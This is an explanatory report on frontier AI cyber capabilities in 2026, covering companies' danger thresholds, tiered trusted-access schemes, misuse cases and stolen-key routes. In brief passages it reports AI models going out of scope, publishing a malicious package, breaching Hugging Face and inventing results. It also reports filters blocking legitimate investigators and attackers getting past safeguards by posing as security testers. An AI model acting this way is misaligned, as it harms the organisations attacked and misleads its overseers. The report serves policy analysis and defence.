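A developer can secure its own test environments and still send the same model to a contractor whose environments are less secure. Anthropic admits that its security work earlier in 2026 overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same rules on isolation, scope, solvable tasks and live monitoring that Anthropic follows in its own tests.

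One contractor's mistake can affect several developers. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* quotes OpenAI as saying that Irregular had added safeguards to its testing environment and communicated about related incidents involving other labs that used it. Common rules would help, because a contractor with several customers could otherwise face different requirements from each.

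Contractors also have to keep intruders from using their access to models. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security research institute, studied the security of outside testers' access to leading models. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the problems include stolen credentials and the lack of a standard procedure for withdrawing access, which means former testers may keep theirs indefinitely. An intruder who took over such an account could gain access to a model with its safeguards already off. RUSI considers permission to change a model's internals particularly dangerous, since an intruder could corrupt the model without anyone noticing.

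The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, partly addresses both problems by recommending limited permissions, credentials that expire quickly and rehearsals of emergency shutdowns. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop shared practices with industry. These practices could later inform formal standards, but the institute is not seeking to make them mandatory.

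For now, developers have the most direct influence over contractors, because they can withhold an unreleased model from a contractor that breaks their rules. They have no such influence over tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards on a computer connected to the internet.

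## Who is given a capable model with fewer safeguards, and how is that decided?

OpenAI sells two models that it rates at the highest level on its own scale of cyber danger. It released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026. Two months later it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, but only to a small number of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the restriction to concern that attackers could use the model to make cyberattacks much more powerful.

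After testing a model, developers judge how dangerous its abilities are, which determines how strong its safeguards need to be. They also choose who can use it with some of those safeguards removed.

### Cyber thresholds in company frameworks

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a document that sets out in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to handle in the usual way. Extra rules apply once a model reaches a set point, called a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum compares several ways to set one. The computing power used in training is the easiest thing to measure, but more of it doesn't always mean more danger. Estimating the risk itself is the most direct approach, but it is hard to do reliably. Most companies settle for capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do.

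The Frontier Model Forum collected these definitions from its members in February 2026:

| Company | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| OpenAI | Critical | It builds zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
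| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations | It can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" |
| Amazon | One level | It gives a "moderately skilled actor" material help in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |
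| Meta | Cyber 1 | It takes over a well-protected, company-sized network from start to finish |

Nearly every company treats a model's ability to find zero-day exploits as a major step. Several also ask whether the model can attack well-protected targets. Some set lower levels as early warnings. Microsoft has four levels, and the lowest covers models that can only gather public information about threats.

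Some of these thresholds are much easier to test than others. Testers can use a cyber range to check fairly directly whether a model meets Meta's definition. Google DeepMind's definition depends on how much extra harm attackers would cause, so a test score covers only part of it. Applying it also requires estimates of how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. When Murray and colleagues asked security experts about both, their answers varied widely.

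The wording of companies' rules also leaves a lot to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum found no agreed meaning for "significant" or "material" help, and little agreement on what counts as good security in a target. Two companies could therefore reach different ratings from the same test results without breaking their own rules.

### From test scores to a rating

No single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence. It suggests checking whether the model is significantly better than other available tools at five tasks:

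- planning an attack
- finding a new zero-day exploit
- writing complex malware
- gaining wider access inside a system
- attacking a hardened target by itself

It remains unclear which combination of results would be enough.

OpenAI had to make this judgement about Astra in August. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded after a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day, 7 August, and began tightening its security before it had finished testing. That was a sensible way to handle an uncertain result, because OpenAI would have lost money and time if the rating was too high, but could have left a dangerous model poorly protected if it was too low.

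By the time OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools, Astra could find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems largely on its own. Irregular judged Astra unable to attack fully hardened targets, but Irregular may use "hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does.

Astra's takeover of UK AISI's Zero Energy network fits OpenAI's rating better, because the agent received only an objective, which is close to what the second half of the Critical definition describes. But the network had no defenders and the agent got an easier start than intended, so even this result doesn't settle the question.

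### What a rating triggers

When a model crosses a threshold, the company generally tests it further, adds safeguards, or restricts its development or release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model rated Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because unreleased models can also do harm. Most of the activity in the July attack on Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

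OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra and limited who could access them. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and then restricted its use for an initial period.

OpenAI already required monitoring for reward-based training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. After 7 August it also required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

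An hour is much shorter than the 15 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over Zero Energy. But it would have been too long in one of Anthropic's incidents, where 15 outside systems downloaded and ran a model's malicious package in less than an hour.

OpenAI released Astra to the public despite its Critical rating, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, and added stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI, Astra is harder to talk out of its refusals than earlier models, and it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged by the company as potentially high risk. OpenAI also monitors the public model's tool use for misaligned behaviour.

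A model's rating measures what it can do, but is a poor guide to which requests it will carry out. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, as High. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Sol carried out 1.5% of requests for advanced attack work, such as linking several exploits together, while GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber would therefore be much more useful to a criminal, so OpenAI needs more than the rating to decide who gets it.

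OpenAI makes both decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. New laws in California and the European Union impose some duties, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how it meets them. But it still defines its most serious risks in the *Preparedness Framework*, which includes practices that go beyond the law. The company that profits from a release therefore also writes and interprets the thresholds, and can change them. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

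### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April the company began expanding it from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*. The scheme is now called Daybreak Access and since August has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

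The programmer at the bakery from earlier sections can ask the public model to review the order page's code and suggest a repair. If someone breaks into the bakery's systems, an analyst with access to the Blue tier can use the model to study the intruder's malware and investigate the break-in. A security firm hired to test whether the bakery's live website can be broken into, by attacking it, would need the Red tier.

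The Blue tier mainly relaxes the filters, while the Red tier gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. Blue makes little difference to the most sensitive requests, because the model's training still leads it to refuse them. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 2.0% of the advanced attack requests with Blue and 1.5% without it. These requests were chosen to be sensitive, so the figures don't measure how useful Blue is for everyday defence.

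By the end of November, OpenAI listed these rules:

| Model | Public | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
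| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The exception for GPT-6 Astra covers Blue users whose organisation has Red approval. OpenAI is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users generally. The access a tier provides can therefore change while its name and entry requirements stay the same.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for a suitable plan and protect their account with a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is signing in. They must also prove their identity, which includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Red is for approved organisations, though OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals.

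Organisations go through a separate review. OpenAI may ask about their security skills and the defensive work they plan to do, and considers how much they could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

An ID check can establish that an applicant is a real person, and a security key makes the account harder to steal. Neither shows what the applicant intends to do, so OpenAI also asks organisations about their work. The checks can also fail. OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and told them to apply again.

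Customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Even with Red, OpenAI may block a request that looks malicious or too ambiguous, or pass it to another model. Ordinary work stays under the standard safeguards unless customers turn on the reduced refusals. Approval doesn't include "zero data retention", under which OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers, so customers who want it have to arrange it separately.

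Some of OpenAI's protections for these customers are only advice. OpenAI recommends running security agents in a sandbox without access to the open internet, monitoring what they do and stating which systems are in scope. It strongly encourages customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. AI companies adopted similar measures for their own tests after the summer's incidents. But OpenAI can stop its own runs when something goes wrong, while a customer's agent works in an environment the customer set up. An agent that leaves its scope there could cause harm even if the customer means well.

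**GPT-6 Cyber** has the tightest conditions. Red customers need separate approval to use it, and OpenAI verifies their security setup first. OpenAI accepts direct requests to the model through its programming interface only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen password would not be enough to use the model that way. Customers with zero data retention must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

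GPT-6 Cyber's test results help explain why OpenAI limits it to approved defenders. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same tools. On ExploitGym, however, it scored 48.5%, only about six points above the published score of Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public. Much of its added risk over Astra therefore probably comes from its greater willingness to do attack work.

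OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This is important for a model that refuses less, because Mythos 5 did not reliably stay in scope when instructed to in UK AISI's replays. OpenAI plans to extend access to all Red customers, so the separate approval would be temporary.

In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including security companies, defence organisations and police forces. The company also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. It gives priority to groups with few security resources, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and the maintainers of open-source software.

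More people benefit from these models than OpenAI has approved. Ordinary Daybreak customers can't pass their access on to anyone else, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate programme that lets partners build Blue or Red models into security products and services. By September the partners had announced more than 35 of these. A bank might then rely on a model through its security supplier without going through OpenAI's review itself. A supplier's product that only returns a list of repairs would be much harder to misuse than one that lets customers direct the agent.

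### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much smaller group when it announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in their own code. The public could not use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations. Each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

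Glasswing has about a tenth as many organisations as Daybreak, but the two totals cover different kinds of access. Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations were all invited to use Anthropic's most restricted model. Daybreak's 2,000 include Blue customers, who can't use OpenAI's specialised cyber models. The number of organisations with a model that will readily carry out attack work would be a better measure of risk, but neither total gives it.

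In October, Anthropic moved from invitations towards a standing application system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualifying security professionals models with less restrictive classifiers. Security teams can apply for whichever of the program's three tiers suits their work. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier.

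All three tiers include Anthropic's most capable models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, so the tiers presumably differ mainly in how much the classifiers block. Anthropic separates the public Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

OpenAI relies more on separately trained models. Changing the classifiers lets a developer adjust access for one customer without training a new model, but the model's own refusals still limit what that customer can do. A specialised model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses fewer requests, but it needs its own tests and rating because the extra training may change its abilities as well as what it refuses.

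### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators such as UK AISI get models with the filters off, often before release. When OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, it planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. The company planned to recommend security controls for the riskier tests, whereas Anthropic asks its outside testers to commit to such controls.

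A tester who has access only to the model can measure its capabilities, but can't tell whether the developer's monitoring works or whether the company has ignored warning signs. Finding that out requires access to internal records and staff. In the autumn of 2026, both companies began giving some outsiders this kind of access.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members now have access similar to an employee's. The company compares them to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This is a clear improvement, since Anthropic could have blocked METR's earlier review of the company's risk report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

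OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies have legitimate reasons to redact. A report might reveal an unpatched vulnerability or explain how to avoid the company's monitors. But a company could also treat an embarrassing test result as confidential, so a right to make narrow redactions protects readers better than a general right to remove confidential material. Readers could judge the redactions more easily if evaluators were able to say how much the company had removed and whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

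Publication delays matter most around a release. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first announcing that it might be Critical. If an assessor had found a serious problem in that time and agreed to wait a month before publishing, customers would have been using the model before they learned of the problem. The agreed scope of a review can matter just as much. For example, METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face attack left out OpenAI's safeguards.

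## How can access given for defence or research lead to misuse?

A criminal who wants to break into a bakery's website needs much the same help from a model as a security firm that the bakery hires to test the site. When a developer removes refusals for the firm, it therefore makes available most of the help the criminal wants, and the model usually can't check whether the bakery agreed to the break-in.

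A filter that relies only on the content of requests can block many defenders, because they probably send far more requests than attackers do. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to build an exploit comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 90% of attackers' requests and 5% of defenders'. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 90 from attackers and 4,995 from defenders, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Trusted access avoids blocking those defenders by checking who the customer is instead of judging each request alone. But anyone who fools the check, or takes over an account that has passed it, then faces much weaker restrictions.

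The evidence on how often this happens is uneven. In the table below, "documented" means a company with direct access to the records has published the case. "Reported" means journalists have described a case that the company has not confirmed. "Hypothetical" means neither the companies' threat reports nor press coverage describes a case.

| Route to misuse | With ordinary models | With restricted cyber models |
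|---|---|---|
| Lying about the purpose | Documented | Hypothetical |
| Stolen accounts | Documented | Attempt documented, but it failed |
| Contractors and suppliers | Documented | Unauthorised use reported, but no attacks |
| Developers' own staff | Hypothetical | Hypothetical |
| Leaked findings | Partly documented | Hypothetical |

The testing incidents of 2026 are weak evidence of how often people lie to get access or steal it, because the people running those tests wanted to measure their models and chose no outside targets. The two problems also need different remedies. A better sandbox would not stop a spy who deliberately points a model at real companies, and Mythos 5 would still have published a malicious package if its testers' IDs had been checked.

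### Operators who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

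Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including credentials that didn't work, so the group using it had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

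Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value" and complained that it lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other companies look for the same intruder. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Critics in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's autonomy and played down the human role. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also reports doubts about how autonomous the operation was.

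The critics have a point about the 80% to 90% figure. Choosing a target takes a few minutes and may matter more than hours of scanning, so a share of the work is a poor measure of who was responsible for the success. But the argument about misuse depends only on the finding that the operators lied about their purpose and Claude did a lot of work for them. That finding also relies on Anthropic's word, though it is an admission that the company's safeguards failed for a time.

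The case is weaker evidence against trusted access than it may seem, because it doesn't show that the group would have passed a real check. Claude Code was a public product, and the group apparently only had to say that they were security testers, without proving it. That is a good reason not to rely on what users say about themselves.

In the report, Anthropic defended releasing such models by arguing that the abilities that make Claude useful in an attack also make it crucial for defence. It said its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case. This is a reasonable argument for giving defenders access, but a much weaker one for giving the same access to people whose identity nobody has checked.

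### Later cases in the threat reports

Other attackers have made similar false claims. Google reported in November 2025 that some had posed as security researchers or as students in a capture-the-flag competition to get help from its Gemini model. The following May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a hacking group that had posed as specialists checking the security of routers and other devices.

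Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of them show how widely the use of agents has spread since the espionage campaign:

| Operators | Organisations targeted | Known to have been breached |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | A handful |
| Russian-speaking group, consistent with state espionage | More than 20 | At least 8 |
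| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | At least 3 |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 |

The hacktivist, working alone, got into at least 14 organisations, including bodies linked to European political parties. The Chinese-speaking group also ran a research programme that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack is no longer strong evidence of who is behind it.

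One complaint about the earlier report was that it lacked indicators of compromise, and this report includes them for several cases. But outsiders still can't check how much of the work Claude did, and Anthropic says it chose the cases because they were notable, not typical.

A broader sample covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to build attack tools such as malware. Many of these people may never have attacked anyone successfully. A ban is evidence of what someone asked for, and the developer often can't see what happened next.

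It is also unclear how much the models added to what attackers could already do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods, not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. A year later, Anthropic found that none of its cases depended on an entirely new kind of attack. Attacks did, however, require less labour. If one person can now run a campaign that used to need a team, more people can attack, and smaller organisations become worth attacking.

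Counts from different companies are hard to combine. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mostly about scams and covert influence operations. This could mean that fewer hackers used OpenAI's models, that OpenAI detected fewer of them, or that it chose to write about other kinds of misuse.

### What identity checks can and can't do

All the cyber misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or the Mythos models, and it attributes this partly to their safeguards. The only misuse case involving those models was distillation, or training another model on their answers.

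This is mildly encouraging for trusted access, but the number of approved organisations is too small for much confidence. Even if Anthropic would have noticed any misuse by the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing, finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5% per organisation, because that rate would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Among the 2,000 organisations and workspaces in OpenAI's scheme, the same rate would mean about 30 cases. Many Glasswing members also joined only in June, so they had little time to misuse their access by the end of August.

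Identity checks should work best against people who open accounts in bulk. Google has found attackers using automated systems to register for AI services and replace accounts as they lose them. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic traced one distillation campaign, which it linked to Alibaba, to more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Requiring a government ID and a physical security key for each account would make opening accounts on this scale far more expensive.

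The checks should work less well against attackers who also have real security careers, since a review of their experience might even count in their favour. One of the two undergraduates had done an internship at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. In a separate case, an attacker linked to the ShinyHunters crime group claimed to have earned bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The attacker said that two companies had paid $2,000 and $5,000, and claimed to have also extorted both.

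None of these cases directly shows how well the vetting schemes work. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many applicants the developers turned down, how many approved customers they later removed for misuse, and how they discovered the misuse.

Monitoring has a better record, although it works only after an attack has begun. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity, which SANS, a security training organisation, considers fast. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. Its response probably limited the damage, but by then the group had got into several targets. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the Zero Energy network in 15 hours, and an agent that fast could do a great deal in two weeks.

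### Stolen accounts

An attacker who can't pass a check can use the account of someone who has passed it. Programs usually connect to an AI model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as that customer.

Attackers already routinely use stolen keys to access ordinary models. The hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign, according to Anthropic. ShinyHunters affiliates stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Attackers can sell a stolen key on criminal markets, or use it to run a model at the owner's expense and hide their requests among the owner's. In every case where Anthropic could trace the keys, they came from its customers' systems, not its own.

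Some attackers set up the AI service themselves. SecurityBrief describes a case from Google in which an intruder entered a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and asked for more computing power.

An identity check doesn't stop someone else from using a customer's key, because the customer has already passed the check. Limited permissions, such as GPT-6 Cyber's list of approved internet addresses, are more useful. An intruder already inside the customer's network could still get through, so the developer also needs to notice when an account's activity changes.

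Logging can reveal that change only if the provider keeps records. With zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep the prompts that might have exposed a thief. This may be why OpenAI requires customers with zero data retention to set up Private Safety Processing before they use GPT-6 Cyber.

At least one group has tried to gain access to an unreleased model. A Russian-speaking criminal group broke into an AI supplier's automated testing sandbox and stole the keys stored there for several developers' models. From the same infrastructure, it then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Its stated aim was to get a pre-release version of Claude, and it tried more than a dozen methods. Anthropic says every attempt failed.

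This shows that criminals will work hard to get restricted models, and that the barriers stopped one determined group. It doesn't show how well the barriers would work against a government with more time and money.

### Contractors and insiders

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum started using Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted cyber model, on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. This is the closest known case of lost control over such a model. The story relied on one unnamed person and on documents that Bloomberg had seen.

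Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training work. So a leak at one supplier may have helped people misuse access at another.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group of unauthorised users used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, but its statement did not confirm that the access had occurred. The company had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

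There appears to be no confirmed public case of someone using stolen or leaked access to a restricted cyber model to attack an organisation. But Bloomberg's account, if correct, shows that Anthropic could lose control of a model within hours of announcing it. No attacks followed, but that seems to have depended on the group's aims, and an espionage service would have had different aims.

The risk also grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of losing control of its account, the chance of at least one loss would be:

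| Organisations with access | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the true figure could easily be higher, since any of an organisation's employees or suppliers might be careless. A developer with thousands of customers should therefore expect to lose control of some accounts and plan to limit what each one can do. Access that expires automatically would help with the leftover accounts that RUSI warned about.

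Insiders at the developers could do more damage, because some of them can access a model's parameters. The evidence for this danger is mainly warnings. In July 2026, former officials told a US congressional committee that China would use a range of intelligence methods against American AI companies and that US agencies had not kept up, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Their warning is plausible, given the value of what the companies hold, but it doesn't show that any employee has passed on a restricted cyber model.

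### Findings that leak before the fix

A defender who uses a capable model to find flaws builds up a list of those that nobody has fixed yet, and someone who steals the list doesn't need the model to find them.

The size of that list depends on how quickly defenders find flaws and how long each one stays open:

Open flaws = flaws found per month × average months until a fix

Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, or roughly 5,000 a month. At that rate, if each fix took three months on average, about 15,000 flaws would be unfixed at any time once the total levelled off. If the extra reports slowed the people writing the fixes, so that each took six months, the total would double to 30,000 with no increase in the rate of discovery. The three and six months are assumptions, but because the time taken to fix flaws makes such a large difference, the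 number found is a poor guide to the danger without the number fixed.

Anthropic found that the ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have earned bug bounties also appeared to be collecting other people's bounty reports to learn about particular targets. The published account doesn't show that any of those reports described an unfixed flaw, and a leak of information about unfixed flaws from a trusted-access scheme remains hypothetical.

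The usual protection is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and both wait until a fix is ready before publishing the details. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a case in which this may have prevented a large attack. It found criminals preparing to use a zero-day in a popular administration tool against many victims at once, and worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw before they could attack. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and build the exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini.

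This is the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI, and it supports both sides of the argument about access. AI helped criminals find a flaw that the maker had missed, so defenders have good reason to search for flaws with equally capable models. But disclosure worked only because Google found the exploit in time, and Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use.

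Coordinated disclosure also creates a risk when a fix is released, because the fix can help attackers build an exploit, as it helped GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber. Attackers can now automate this step. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found an attack framework exploiting already patched flaws without human input. Installing the patches protected against those exploits, so the danger fell on organisations that update slowly.

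Defenders can leave fewer details of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. They can send a tested repair with each report, which reduces the time until a fix, and store the details in as few places as possible. If they report flaws faster without doing either, the details may just end up on the maker's computer instead of the finder's.

### The dispute over Cathedral

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, founded the company, which sells AI security tools to the government and businesses. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Anthropic confirmed limited access.

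Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws within set rules. The agents got in through business software from other companies, which Anthropic used for administration and sales. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Washington Post*'s reading of Cathedral's draft findings, gives both sides:

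| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and internal chats about advanced AI models | Limited parts of its sales, staff and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but no model parameters or customers' conversations with Claude |
| Whether Cathedral followed the rules | It followed good research practice and kept access to data to an absolute minimum | It broke some of the programme's rules and did not fully disclose what it had done |
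| What the case means | Ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced companies | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

Each company has an interest in its own version. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post* and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Stamos said connecting outside software to company systems is a risk for everyone, but thought Anthropic could have managed that risk better.

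The 12 hours came after several days in which, according to Anthropic, Cathedral tried and failed to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral then turned to the outside tools. The agents therefore found a weak route quickly after failing on a stronger one, as a real intruder would. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

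Cathedral told Anthropic what it had found, and no published account says it meant to do harm, so the case isn't misuse in the same sense as the espionage campaign. People familiar with the matter said that Cathedral wanted to draw attention to security problems at leading AI companies. The programme had written rules, but the two companies still disagree about whether Cathedral stayed within its permission.

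Logs could help show what the agents did, but only if they covered the outside software as well as Anthropic's own systems. Tighter permissions for that software would have limited what the agents could reach, whoever was directing them. Vetting would have helped less, because Cathedral is a real security company with a plausible defensive purpose. A developer reviewing its application for a less restricted model would have had little reason to refuse before October, and would now have to decide whose account to believe.

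## What do limits on access cost defenders, and how long do they hold attackers back?

Limits meant for attackers also stop some defenders. In July, while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to work out from the attack log what the intruder had done. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face concluded that the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

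The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines. It helped them do in hours work that would usually take days, including working out which credentials the intruder had touched and which of its actions were decoys. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

The intruder faced no filters because OpenAI had switched them off for its test. Security chiefs quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* found this imbalance striking. One of them, Diana Kelley of Noma Security, went too far in arguing that no leading developer offered investigators a verified way past the filters, since OpenAI had launched its trusted-access scheme in February. But OpenAI added Hugging Face to the scheme only after the incident, and a company under attack can't wait for an application to be approved.

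Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before they need it. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The filters did it little harm because it had an alternative. That alternative may not always exist, because the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models at the time, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

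### What defenders have found

The main argument for wider access is that these models cheaply find serious flaws in systems people already depend on. In a trial published in June 2026, staff from nine British government organisations spent a month using leading models to search their public source code for flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings, some of which the teams already knew about and had guarded against. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

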